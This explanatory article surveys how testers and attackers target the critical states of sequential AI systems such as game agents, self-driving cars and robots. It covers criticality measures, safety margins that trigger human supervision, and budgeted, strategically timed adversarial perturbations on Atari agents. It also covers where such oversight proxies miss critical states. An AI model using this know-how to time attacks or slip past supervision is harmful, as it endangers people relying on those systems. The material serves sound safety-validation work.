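# Attacking and testing AI systems at the states where errors matter most

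## What does it mean to aim a test at the states that matter most?

Stress-testing an AI system means running it under conditions likely to make it fail, so that its makers learn how and how often it fails. An attack uses much the same methods to do damage. Both work differently on a system that acts over many steps, such as a video-game player, a self-driving car or a language model running commands on a computer. Such a system may make thousands of decisions in a row, and most of them can go slightly wrong without anyone noticing, but a few cannot. An aimed attack or test concentrates on those few.

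### An hour of empty road

Suppose a self-driving car spends an hour on an empty road and then comes to a crossing where a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb. If the software sets the steering and speed ten times a second, it makes 36,000 choices during the empty hour and only about 30 at the crossing, which takes perhaps three seconds.

Researchers describe such a drive in terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. A *state* is the situation the system is in when it chooses its next action, which here means the car's position and speed, the road, and whoever else is on it. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the system uses to choose an action in each state. The whole drive is an *episode*. Designers attach a number, the *reward*, to what happens at each step, such as a small bonus for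 every metre of progress and a huge penalty for a collision. The *return* is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the episode. The same terms apply to a language model, where the state is the text so far and an action is the next piece of text.

A *perturbation* is a change that an attacker or tester makes to what the system observes, does or meets in its surroundings. For a self-driving car, noise in the camera image changes what the car observes, overriding one steering command changes what it does, and a simulated pedestrian who breaks into a run changes what it meets. Engineers who test cars and aircraft more often say "disturbance". Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation*, an introduction to the field, lists sensor noise, other agents' behaviour and the weather as examples of disturbances.

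An error is a wrong action in one state, whereas a failure is an outcome that the testers have declared unacceptable in advance. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define a failure as any violation of a stated safety property, for example that the test vehicle must not hit pedestrians. Checking that property means looking at both the car and the pedestrian over a whole course of events. On an empty road, a car that drifts ten centimetres towards the verge is still far from a failure, because it has dozens of further choices in which to correct itself. A car that accelerates for half a second with a pedestrian just ahead may have none.

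*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) gives the same contrast in the video game Pong. The paddle can move the wrong way and still get back in time while the ball is far away, but one wrong move can lose the point when the ball is close. A *critical state* is one in which a wrong action does far more harm than in most other states, and *criticality* measures that expected harm. There are several such measures, and Grushin and colleagues use the expected drop in reward when random actions replace the policy's own for a set number of steps.

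### Frequency, error and cost

What a state contributes to the harm a system does depends on how often the state comes up, how likely the system is to err there, and what the error costs. Multiply the three for each state, add up the products, and the result is the expected loss:

expected loss = Σ n(s) × e(s) × c(s)

The sum Σ is over all states s. Here n(s) is the expected number of times state s comes up in the period considered, e(s) is the probability of an error each time, and c(s) is the average harm from such an error.

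Now suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions. Of these, 9,990 are routine, and the other ten are irreversible, like the car's choices at the crossing or a language model's command to delete the only copy of a database. Every decision has a 1% chance of error, but an error causes a loss of 1 in a routine decision and 100,000 in an irreversible one. The routine decisions contribute 9,990 × 0.01 × 1 = 99.9 to the expected loss, and the irreversible ones contribute 10 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 10,000. A developer has the resources to halve the errors in only one group.

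| | Expected errors | Error rate | Expected loss | Cut in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 1% | 10,099.9 | none |
| Halve the routine errors | 50.05 | 0.5005% | 10,049.95 | about 0.5% |
| Halve the irreversible errors | 99.95 | 0.9995% | 5,099.9 | about 49.5% |

Anyone who judges the two options by error rate will pick the much worse one. Watching the system run may not help much either. All ten irreversible decisions go right with probability 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. So in about nine runs in ten the loss is around 100, from routine slips alone, while the average over all runs is about 10,100. Most of the expected loss comes from the one run in ten in which an irreversible decision goes wrong, and the developer probably has not seen such a run yet.

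High cost alone doesn't make a state the right target, though. The expected loss from a group of decisions is the number of decisions times the error rate times the cost of an error. If an irreversible error cost 500 instead of 100,000, the routine decisions would account for two thirds of the loss. (The two groups contribute equally at a cost of 999.) If the cost stayed at 100,000 but earlier work had cut the error rate in the ten irreversible decisions to one in a million, they would contribute a loss of only 1, and the developer would do better to work on the routine ones.

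The sum also treats states as more separate than they are. An error in one state changes which states come next. For example, a car that speeds on the empty road arrives at the crossing with less room to brake. c(s) can include these knock-on effects, but then counting the later errors in their own states as well would count them twice. The dependence between states hardly matters when ranking groups of decisions as different as those in the example, but it does matter for finer comparisons.

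This arithmetic is not new. Gutjahr (1995), in *Optimal test distributions for software failure cost estimation*, proposed measuring a program's unreliability by its expected failure cost over the inputs it will receive in use, so that severe failures would count more than mild ones. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, a standard theoretical comparison of ways to test software, instead rank bugs only by how much they add to the chance of failure. In a footnote, they concede that consequences vary greatly from bug to bug and suggest applying the analysis separately to failures at each level of severity.

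If one outcome is bad enough, its harm outweighs everything else. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a self-driving car company that decides one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Any car with a higher chance of such an accident than one in 100 million per mile then has a negative expected return, so the company should keep it off the road, however smoothly it drives the rest of the time.

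The weak point of the three-factor sum is that someone has to supply the factors. Carmakers have long experience of this because ISO 26262, their main standard for the safety of electronics, rates each hazard by three similar factors. These are the severity of the accident, the exposure (how often the dangerous situation arises) and the controllability (the chance that the driver or others nearby can still avoid the harm), which is related to the error rate but not the same. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a review for the US road-safety regulator, gives the example of a driver who leaves the highway on a tightly curved ramp with adaptive cruise control switched on. The front radar has a limited view, and the car may run into the one ahead. Severity gets a high rating. But the situation is fairly uncommon, and the standard's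 tables count the loss of a driver-assistance system as easy to control, so the combined rating is not safety-critical. Van Eikema Hommes doubts that anyone has evidence for the controllability rating, and recommends using severity alone where valid statistics are missing.

That caution is sensible, because people can dismiss almost any hazard by guessing that its probability is low. But a tester with a thousand severe hazards and no estimate of their frequency cannot decide which to look at first.

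Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, warn of the opposite mistake, which is spending a whole testing budget on adversarial examples that almost never occur in practice. An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a neural network give a wrong answer. They cite older work on conventional software in which about a third of the bugs would have taken 5,000 years of ordinary use to show up. They argue that spending the entire budget on such bugs would be unwise, and they are right if all bugs do equal harm. But a bug that appears once in 5,000 years of running time appears about once a year across 5,000 machines running continuously. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm the bug does, c(s), which their argument leaves out.

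### Attackers and testers

An attacker wants the most damage from the fewest perturbations, because each one takes effort and risks discovery. The *attack budget* is the number of steps in an episode that the attacker may perturb. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) puts this in mathematical form. In an episode of L steps, the attacker sets a switch b for each step, 1 to perturb and 0 to hold back, and picks a perturbation δ to go with it. The aim is to

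minimise the expected return, subject to b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L ≤ Γ

where Γ is the attack budget and is far smaller than L. The attacker thus has to settle both when to attack and how. An exact solution is out of reach for long episodes, because the size of the problem grows exponentially with L, and the paper handles the two questions separately with rules of thumb.

The word "budget" has another use in this literature. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "perturbation budget" (ε) to mean the limit on how large each change to the input may be, regardless of how many steps are attacked. Two attacks that each alter five steps can therefore differ greatly in strength if one may only slightly change a few pixels and the other may change the whole image.

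Suppose an attacker in the worked example can perturb ten steps and, for simplicity, that every perturbation causes an error. Attacking ten routine decisions causes a loss of 10, while attacking ten irreversible ones causes a loss of a million. The first two factors in the sum, how often a state occurs and how likely the policy is to err there, matter little to the attacker, because the state only has to occur once and the perturbation causes the error. The attacker's choice of states therefore depends on how large a loss an error would cause and how easily the policy can be made to err.

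Testers need all three factors, but they have a different constraint, the *test budget*, which is the number of trials they can run or the money they can spend. An experiment can have both a test budget and an attack budget. For example, a tester who can run 1,000 simulated drives and perturbs at most ten steps in each has a test budget of 1,000 drives and an attack budget of ten steps per drive. In *red-teaming*, a tester takes an attacker's role and deliberately tries to make a system fail so that its makers learn how it fails.

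Testers also borrow other tools from attackers. In Corso and colleagues' set-up, an "adversary" may choose any sequence of disturbances x, but each sequence has a probability p(x), an estimate of how likely it is in the real environment. An attacker can ignore p(x), but a tester needs it to estimate how likely a crash found in the simulator is to happen on the road.

No such link is obvious for malicious attacks. Zhao and colleagues restrict their method to naturally occurring perturbations because attackers' behaviour is hard to predict with a probability distribution. Attackers choose when to attack, and they change methods when one stops working. A *failure rate* is the probability of a defined failure under the conditions the system will meet in use, so a failure rate "under attack" means little until someone specifies what the attacker can perturb, how often, and how many attempts they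 get.

### Finding a failure and measuring a failure rate

Even with no attacker in the picture, testers may be after quite different things. Corso and colleagues separate three tasks:

- Falsification: find any x that leads to a failure.
- Most-likely failure analysis: among all the x that lead to a failure, find the one with the highest p(x).
- Failure probability estimation: compute the total probability of all the x that lead to a failure.

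The first two end with a single example in hand. The third ends with a number, and no single example can supply it. Uesato and colleagues draw the same line between what they call failure search and risk estimation. Their failure search stops at the first catastrophic failure, and the score is how few episodes it took. Their risk estimation has to land within a chosen factor of the true probability, say between half and double, with high confidence. (They ask for a factor because an error of 0.001 either way is useless when the true rate may be one in a million.)

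Finding a failure and estimating the failure rate call for opposite behaviour from the tester. If a tester knew how likely the system was to fail from each possible starting situation, the quickest way to find a failure, as Uesato and colleagues point out, would be to run the system repeatedly from the worst one. But the tester would learn almost nothing about the overall failure rate, because every run would start from the same situation.

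Suppose a search in simulation finds a collision at the crossing with a pedestrian in a grey coat who steps out from behind a van at dusk. The engineers now know that the car can fail, and they have a case to study and repair. They don't know whether it fails at one crossing in a thousand or one in ten million, because a good enough search would have found the collision either way. They can't use the search's success rate as the car's failure rate either. If 30 of a red team's 100 attempts succeed, the 30% reflects the team's skill and choice of cases as much as the system's weakness.

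According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods, which search for failures, also tend to converge on one failure, typically the most likely or most severe, and leave other kinds unexplored. This is a drawback when a system has several unrelated weaknesses. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists the variety of failures and their rarity among the many challenges in testing self-driving cars.

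A search that finds no failures is even harder to interpret, because the system may be safe or the search may have been weak. Stanford AI Lab listed as an open question how sure one can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), on the testing of ships, still presents falsification as a way to find counterexamples, not to prove that the system is correct.

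Software engineers were already having this argument in the 1990s. Frankl and colleagues distinguish "debug testing", which hunts for bugs, from "operational testing", which runs a program on the mix of inputs that users will give it and waits for failures. Only operational testing gives a defensible estimate of reliability, and only if the mix is truly representative. Their analysis shows that debug testing produces the more reliable program in some cases but not in others. The method that finds failures most readily can leave a program less reliable if the faults it finds are trivial ones that users would hardly ever have met.

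*Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) says that a tester of neural networks has either a set of tests that exposes failures but does not represent real use, or a representative set that exposes few failures. The paper's method tries to get both from one set, by picking cases from operational data that are likely to go wrong while still estimating the network's accuracy in use. Random testing draws cases as they occur in use and counts the failures. This makes the tests representative, but the rarer the failure is, the more trials are needed.

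## How can one tell which states matter?

A person watching a game of Pong can usually point out the moments when the choice of move mattered. But an episode can run to thousands of steps, so researchers have proposed at least half a dozen measures of importance that a computer can calculate for each state. These measures often rank states differently, and some rank a state where the choice is trivial above one where a wrong choice is disastrous.

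### The gap between good and bad actions

Most of the measures start from the *Q-value*, written Q(s, a). This is the return a system can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its usual policy from then on. If every action in a state has the same Q-value, it makes no difference which one the system takes. The simplest measure of a state's importance is therefore the gap between the best action and the worst:

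I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

*Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) used this gap, I(s), to decide when one game-playing program should advise another. The teacher had already learned the game but could give advice only a fixed number of times. It could use up the advice at the start, when the student knew least, or save it for states where I(s) was above a threshold. In Pac-Man, I(s) was high beside a ghost, where a wrong turn can end the game, and low where the choice of turn hardly matters. The same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the student received it.

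The formula came from earlier work by Clouse, who had used it to estimate how confident a learner was. Under that interpretation, a teacher should step in when the gap is small, because a learner whose Q-values are nearly equal doesn't know what to do. Amir, Kamar and colleagues tested both rules in Pac-Man in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (2016). One student asked for help when the gap between its own Q-values was large, and another when it was small. Both learned faster than a student without advice, with no significant difference between them. A student did much better when the teacher stepped in if the teacher's Q-values marked the state as important and the student was about to make the wrong move. After 200 training games, that student averaged 3,056 points, compared with 2,688 under the next best rule.

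A poorly trained agent's Q-values are too noisy to show reliably which states matter, so it is difficult to test a weak agent using its own Q-values. Amir and Amir (2018) may have had this problem in *HIGHLIGHTS*, where they used the gap to pick short clips of a Pac-Man agent's play. Their 40 participants chose the better of two agents more often after seeing these clips than after seeing random ones or the start of the game. But participants rated the clips as significantly more helpful only for the best-trained agent. Amir and Amir suggest that the weaker agents' clips may have shown the wrong moments because those agents' Q-values were less accurate.

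The gap also depends on the worst available action, however unlikely it is. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a car on a straight road with no traffic, where the gap is large because a driver who suddenly turned the wheel could hit a wall. By this measure, most of the 36,000 choices in the hour on the empty road might count as critical. The paper suggests giving more weight to plausible actions.

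Averaging over the actions makes the measure less sensitive to a single terrible action. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) subtracts the average Q-value from the best. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) uses the variance of the Q-values, treating all actions as equally likely. This equals the average amount by which the variance of the return falls once the action is fixed. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also measures how much the expected return varies between actions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

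Grushin and colleagues object that variance can rank one state above another where mistakes do more harm. Suppose one state has 21 actions, of which the policy's choice earns 100 and all the others earn −100. Replacing the choice with a random action loses about 190 on average, and the variance is about 1,814. In a second state, the 21 actions earn −100, −90, −80 and so on up to 100. A random action there loses only 100 on average, but the variance is about 3,667.

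For robot arms, *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026) still uses the worst case, but only among small errors around the intended movement. It trains a second policy to add the most damaging disturbance it can find within a fixed limit, and scores each state by how much that disturbance raises the risk of failure. When a robot picks up a hammer, the score peaks just before the grasp, while the gripper is lining up with the handle but not yet touching it. The variance of the Q-values and the best-minus-average gap both peak later, during contact, and miss the alignment stage.

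Testers have to choose the limit on disturbance size carefully, because no state looks critical if it is too tight and every state does if it is too loose. In a cube-stacking task, where each action runs from −1 to 1, random disturbances of up to 0.001 at every step cut the success rate from 72% to 64%, and disturbances of up to 0.02 cut it to zero.

To check their score, Ciftci and colleagues applied the learned disturbance only at the highest-scoring steps, 5% to 30% of all steps depending on the task. The success rate fell by 13 to 20 percentage points, compared with 1 to 6 points when they disturbed the same fraction of steps at random. Random noise within the same limit at the high-scoring steps lowered it by only 0 to 3 points. So a state can be very sensitive to an error in one direction and much less sensitive to errors in almost every other direction, and a tester who tries random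 errors may well conclude that the state is safe.

### Confidence and stakes

Q-values are not always available. Some training methods produce a policy that gives each action a probability, π(a|s), and no Q-values. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses those probabilities to time its attacks, through what one can call the preference gap:

c(s) = max π(a|s) − min π(a|s)

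The idea is that a well-trained policy with no preference is probably in a state where any action will do. If it puts nearly all its probability on one action, that action is probably important. *Entropy* is a similar measure that uses all the actions:

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

The entropy of a policy's action distribution at a state is zero when the policy always takes the same action there and highest when all actions are equally likely. In one of their two definitions, Huang and colleagues call a state critical if this entropy is below a threshold.

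The preference gap and entropy both measure the policy's confidence, not how much a mistake would matter. Suppose the two available actions in state A have Q-values of 10 and 9.9, and the policy chooses the better one with probability 0.99. In state B the Q-values are 10 and −1000, and the policy chooses the better action with probability 0.6. The preference gap is 0.98 in A and 0.20 in B, and entropy is 0.06 in A and 0.67 in B. Both measures therefore identify A as the critical state, although a mistake there lowers the expected return by only 0.1, compared with 1,010 in B.

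For systems that output Q-values, *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* first turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where T is a constant. With T = 1, the preference gap is 0.05 in A and almost exactly 1 in B, so the measure correctly ranks B above A. But two Q-values 20 apart also give a gap of almost exactly 1, so the measure can't distinguish a loss of 20 from a loss of 1,000.

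Huang and colleagues point out that confidence can mislead, because ordinary training may produce an almost deterministic policy, which makes every state look critical. They used a training method that rewards randomness as well as return, so that the policy acts randomly where the choice matters little and consistently where it matters a lot. They still found Q-values more reliable, because a policy can raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of its environment.

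They wanted to help people decide how far to trust a robot. In their main study, 60 people judged two simulated driving policies, one that crashed once every 700 steps and one that crashed once every 640. Some participants saw how each policy acted in ten critical states, while others saw random states or a minute of ordinary driving. Only those who saw the critical states took control from the worse policy significantly more often than from the better one.

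An earlier study of 72 people, using hand-picked states from Pong, was less encouraging. Participants trusted a policy much less after seeing it take a wrong action in a critical state. But their trust ratings did not fall when the states they were shown left out a critical one that the policy had failed to recognise.

In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for language-model agents that answer questions by searching the web: entropy was higher in the critical states. At each of 294 states, they drew new actions from the model, let it finish the task from each one without further randomness, and took the standard deviation of the final reward as the state's criticality. More than half of the states scored close to zero, and about 10% scored above 0.4. If an answer is either right or wrong, a score above 0.4 means that between 20% and 80% of the new actions led to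 a right answer.

This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, who had trained their policies to be firm when the stakes were high. It also follows partly from Shen and colleagues' definition, which takes the alternative actions from the model itself. A state in which the model always does the same thing therefore scores zero, even if that action is always disastrous. Low entropy can mean high stakes in one system and low stakes in another, so a tester needs to check which applies before setting a threshold.

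### How the losses add up

A Q-value gap gives the cost of one wrong action. For several wrong actions there is a result called the *performance difference lemma*, from a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford. Let π be the system's normal policy and μ the policy that results when someone perturbs some of its actions. J is the expected return over a whole episode, and V(s) is the expected return from state s under π. Then

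J(π) − J(μ) = E[ Σ (V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

The sum runs over the steps t of an episode, and E is the average over episodes played with μ. V and Q are the normal policy's value functions, but the states and actions come from the perturbed run.

The proof uses the fact that Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected value of the next reward rₜ plus V(sₜ₊₁), so on average each term in the sum equals V(sₜ) − rₜ − V(sₜ₊₁). The −V(sₜ₊₁) in each term cancels the V(sₜ₊₁) in the next, and V is zero at the end of the episode because there is no more reward to come. This leaves V(s₀) minus all the reward collected in the perturbed run, which on average is J(π) − J(μ). With discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, each term shrinks with t but the argument is the same.

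If the normal policy always takes the same action in a given state, V(s) is the Q-value of that action. Each step the attacker leaves alone then contributes zero, and each perturbed step contributes the difference in Q-value between the intended action and the one the system took. The total loss is the sum of these differences along the altered path.

It matters that the gaps are measured along the altered path, because one error can make a later one much worse. Suppose a car's expected return is 100. Speeding up on the empty road lowers that by only 1, because the car can still brake in time at the crossing. Braking half a second late lowers it by 5 if the car arrives at its normal speed and by 500 if it arrives fast. An attacker who causes both errors therefore causes a loss of 1 + 500 = 501, but a tester who had measured the gaps only in normal drives would have predicted 1 + 5 = 6. The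 most critical states may be ones that the system reaches only after something has already gone wrong.

The lemma also removes the double counting in the three-factor sum. Each gap measures the loss from one error if the system returns to its normal policy straight afterwards. It therefore includes that error's knock-on effects but not the losses from later errors, which have their own terms.

Ciftci and colleagues use the lemma to show that a robot that learns by imitating an expert falls short of the expert by at most about a constant times the average, over the states the expert visits, of criticality multiplied by the squared size of the robot's error. This is close to multiplying how often a state occurs by the size of the error there and by how much errors there matter. The proof assumes that the Q-values are exact and that the expert's actions are the best of those nearby. They present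 the bound as motivation for their score and don't guarantee that it holds for the trained version.

### Random actions and true criticality

Grushin and colleagues wanted a definition that could serve as a standard for all these measures. They named the expected loss from n random actions in a row, starting at time t, *true criticality*:

c(t, n) = E[return from t under the policy] − E[return from t with n random actions first]

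Each random action is chosen uniformly from all available actions, including the one the policy would have chosen. The result is in units of reward, such as points lost in Pong. By the performance difference lemma, it also equals a sum over the n random steps. Each term is the policy's expected return from the state reached at that step, minus the average Q-value of the actions available there.

In state A, the policy's expected return is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 9.9 = 9.999, and a random action earns 9.95 on average, so true criticality for one random action is about 0.05. In state B, the policy's expected return is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1000 = −394, and a random action earns −495 on average, so true criticality is 101 and B now correctly ranks above A.

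Suppose instead that the policy always takes the disastrous action in B. Its expected return is −1000, a random action still earns −495 on average, and true criticality is −505. In a sense, this makes B the safest state in the episode to interfere with, because the policy can't do any worse there. With two actions, true criticality for one step is (p − ½) times the Q-value gap, where p is the probability that the policy picks the better action, so it is zero for a policy that picks each action half the time.

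*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this blind spot by defining critical states as those where changing the policy brings the largest gain. In a key-fetching task, picking up the key was critical, and another state was critical because the starting policy had a flaw there. One formula for this gain is the best Q-value minus the policy's expected return. In state B that gives 10 − (−394) = 404, which is the 40% chance of an error times the 1,010 drop in return it causes.

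| Measure | State A | State B | State B if the policy is always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference gap | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Entropy | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Best minus worst Q-value | 0.1 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| Best minus average Q-value | 0.05 | 505 | 505 |
| Standard deviation when the policy chooses again | 0.01 | 495 | 0 |
| True criticality, one random action | 0.05 | 101 | −505 |
| Chance of error × cost | 0.001 | 404 | 1,010 |

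The best-minus-worst gap suits an attacker who can force the wrong action. The quantity in the last row, multiplied by how often the state comes up, is the state's term in the tester's three-factor sum. True criticality matches neither exactly, but a tester can measure it without knowing the best action or trusting the policy's own Q-values.

Grushin and colleagues considered comparing the policy with a perfect one, but finding a perfect policy may be impossible in practice. They also rejected forcing the action that the policy ranks worst. Grushin, Woods and colleagues had explained in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that a policy may rank actions wrongly, so the one it ranks worst may not be bad.

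### From simulation to safety margins

Even with only a few actions available, there are far too many sequences of n actions to try them all, so Grushin and colleagues sample them at random. They save the state of the simulator at time t, run the normal policy from there and record the return. Then they go back to the saved state, take n random actions, let the policy continue, and record the return again. They repeat this at least ten times, continuing until they are 95% confident that the average loss is accurate to within 0.2 of a unit of reward. Each run stops after 459 steps, by which point discounting has reduced any further reward to less than 1% of its value.

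Measuring true criticality is too slow for a system in operation. Collecting the data for two Atari games, with two agents per game, took about a week on a desktop computer. Grushin and colleagues therefore combine true criticality with a *proxy*, a cruder measure that the system can compute instantly. In each game, the agent trained with A3C outputs action probabilities, and its proxy is the gap between the largest and smallest log probabilities. The agent trained with APE-X outputs Q-values, and its proxy is the gap between the largest and smallest Q-values.

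For each agent, they ran 1,000 episodes and picked one moment in each. They chose half of the moments at random and the other half to cover the range of proxy values evenly, because high values are rare. At each moment, they measured true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. They used these data to estimate, for each proxy value and number of random actions, a loss that true criticality stays below in 95% of cases.

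The *safety margin* is the largest number of random actions that keeps this 95% figure within a loss the user is willing to accept. A lookup table maps proxy values to margins. During operation, the system computes its proxy, looks up the margin, and can call for a human if the margin is small. A margin of 4 random actions is much easier to interpret than a proxy value of 5.3.

Pong and Beamrider, a game in which the player's ship shoots at enemies, were quite different tests. The Pong agents won almost every point, but the A3C agent's proxy still reflected true criticality poorly and seemed to understate the importance of situations with middling values. For the APE-X agent, 16 random actions sometimes did more harm than 32, because the agent kept playing badly after the random actions ended and lost a second point. When Grushin and colleagues checked the 95% figures on 200 held-out moments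 per agent, the figures held in 93% to 100% of cases across both games.

In Beamrider, where the agents played at an intermediate level, the margins shrank before the ship was destroyed. If the user accepts a loss of 1, the A3C agent's margin averaged 9.2 random actions over the whole game but 2.5 one step before the end. The APE-X agent's margin fell from 4.7 to 2.0.

The paper's best-known figure, that the lowest 5% of safety margins contained 47% of losses, comes from the A3C agent in Beamrider. Just before 47% of that agent's destructions, the proxy value was among the top 5% of all values. For the APE-X agent, the share was 22%, still more than four times the 5% expected from picking moments at random. Pong has no such figure because the agents rarely lost points.

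Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the losses. That seems optimistic, because they measured whether an alarm would have sounded one step before the end, a fraction of a second in an Atari game, and did not test whether anyone could still have prevented the loss. More than half of the A3C agent's losses and 78% of the APE-X agent's would have come without an alarm.

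It is also a little surprising that the method worked here, because the agent usually loses the ship through its own bad choices, and true criticality is low when the policy is already wrong. Grushin and colleagues explain that the proxy tends to stay high anyway, because the agent has learned from similar situations in which the choice mattered. The proxy was therefore useful by luck, since it helped only because it differed from true criticality, the measure they had calibrated it against.

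### Critical states that nobody flagged

Researchers had usually tested a criticality measure by perturbing the system at the steps with the highest scores, and judged the measure good if the return fell a lot. Grushin and colleagues point out that this test penalizes false alarms but ignores missed critical states. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 states are critical and a measure flags only ten, all correctly. Perturbing those ten greatly reduces the return, so the measure passes. The test doesn't detect the 90 missed states because it never perturbs states with low scores.

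Critical states that a proxy misses hardly matter to an attacker, who may need only ten good targets, but they are a serious problem for someone deciding which states are safe to leave unwatched. Grushin and colleagues therefore measured true criticality at low proxy values too. If a proxy misses many critical states, the 95% figure at low values rises and the safety margins shrink, so the user gets too many warnings instead of too few.

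This works only if the missed states are common enough to show up in the sample. If one step in 1,000 is critical despite a low proxy value, 500 randomly chosen steps have a 61% chance of including none. A 95% figure also doesn't measure how bad the other 5% of cases are, so a state that is harmless 96% of the time and catastrophic 4% of the time can have a comfortable margin.

The data are also sparsest where the proxy is highest. Grushin and colleagues dropped the 5% of moments with the highest proxy values before making their tables, because there were too few to give reliable figures. They estimate that the true confidence level for a given proxy value could be up to ten percentage points below the nominal 95%. They suggest that a cautious user could use a 99% level instead, but only nine or ten of the remaining 950 moments would lie above that line, spread over the whole range of proxy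 values.

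## How much damage can a few well-timed perturbations do?

One perturbed step can crash a simulated racing car, and two can make a Pong agent miss a ball it would otherwise have returned. In most of these results, the attackers had a copy of the agent's network, could practise as often as they liked, and could interfere at any moment they chose.

An attacker with a budget of N can perturb at most N steps of an episode. Each perturbed step is called a strike, and the attacker tries to choose the strikes that lower the return the most.

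To create the perturbation, researchers mostly borrow methods for fooling image classifiers. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the probability of each action, then adjust the pixels until the network picks the action the attacker wants. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single calculation, and slower methods repeat it to find smaller or more reliable changes. In *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019) instead attack the actions themselves, which in a machine are the commands to its actuators. The choice of method matters little for timing, which depends on which actions the attacker can force at a given step.

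### Saving a strike for later

Suppose the attacker knows the policy and how the environment responds to each action. Whether to strike now depends on the current state and on how many strikes are left, so the attacker's own state is the pair (s, k), where k is the number of strikes left. Let D(s, k) be the largest expected loss of return that the attacker can still cause from there. With no strikes left, or at the end of the episode, D is zero. Otherwise

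D(s, k) = max { E[D(s′, k)], maxₐ ( V(s) − Q(s, a) + E[D(s′ₐ, k − 1)] ) }

The first term is the value of waiting. The system takes its normal action and moves to the next state s′, where the attacker still has k strikes. The second term is the value of striking. The attacker forces the most damaging available action a, which lowers the system's expected return by V(s) − Q(s, a) if it behaves normally afterwards. The attacker then has k − 1 strikes left in the next state, s′ₐ. The attacker can compute D for every state and every number of strikes by working backwards from the end of the episode.

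An attacker with a single strike should use it now if the loss it would cause is at least as large as the expected loss from saving it. Suppose a strike would cause a loss of 3 at step 20 or 10 at step 60. An attacker who strikes whenever the loss exceeds a fixed threshold of 2 strikes at step 20 and causes a loss of 3. An attacker who follows the rule compares 3 with 10 and waits. If the later chance comes up only with probability p and there are no other chances, waiting is worth 10p, so the attacker should wait only if p is above 0.3.

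Raising the threshold to 5 fixes this episode, but in an episode where no loss exceeds 3, the attacker would never strike. The right threshold is high while better chances are likely to come, and it drops to zero at the last step, when a saved strike can no longer be used. It also depends on k, because an attacker with plenty of strikes can usually use one on a smaller loss without missing a larger one later.

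A second strike can add far more damage than the first. In the earlier example of the speeding car, one strike can cause a loss of at most 5, but two can cause a loss of 501. The first strike, which makes the car speed on the empty road, causes a loss of only 1 by itself, so an attacker with a threshold of 2 would never make it. The recursion finds this attack because D(s′ₐ, 1) is 500 once the car is speeding.

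Researchers can fill in D exactly only in small problems, so their attacks on games and simulated robots are approximations. The best-known one uses a fixed threshold.

### A quarter of the steps

An early attack on game-playing agents perturbed every frame. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* introduced the *strategically timed attack*, in which the attacker perturbs a frame only when the preference gap between the agent's most and least preferred actions reaches a threshold β. The perturbation makes the agent take its least preferred action.

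In the paper's example from Pong, the gap is below the threshold at step 25, when the ball is far away, and above it at step 84. A small perturbation at step 84 turns an upward move into a downward one, and the agent eventually misses the ball. The perturbations are hard to see because the search for each one stopped when the largest change to any pixel was below 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two grey levels out of 255.

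The experiments covered five Atari games (Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command), with agents trained by two algorithms, DQN and A3C. By varying β, the researchers plotted the score against the share of steps attacked. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking every step. The DQN agents were more vulnerable than the A3C agents in most of the games, but not in Pong.

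A quarter of the steps is still a lot, 500 strikes in an episode of 2,000 steps. The attacker can't fix that number in advance because β controls it only indirectly. The paper also doesn't compare the timed attack with one that makes the same number of strikes at random steps. The result therefore shows that three quarters of the strikes in a constant attack are unnecessary, but not how much of the timed attack's damage is due to good timing.

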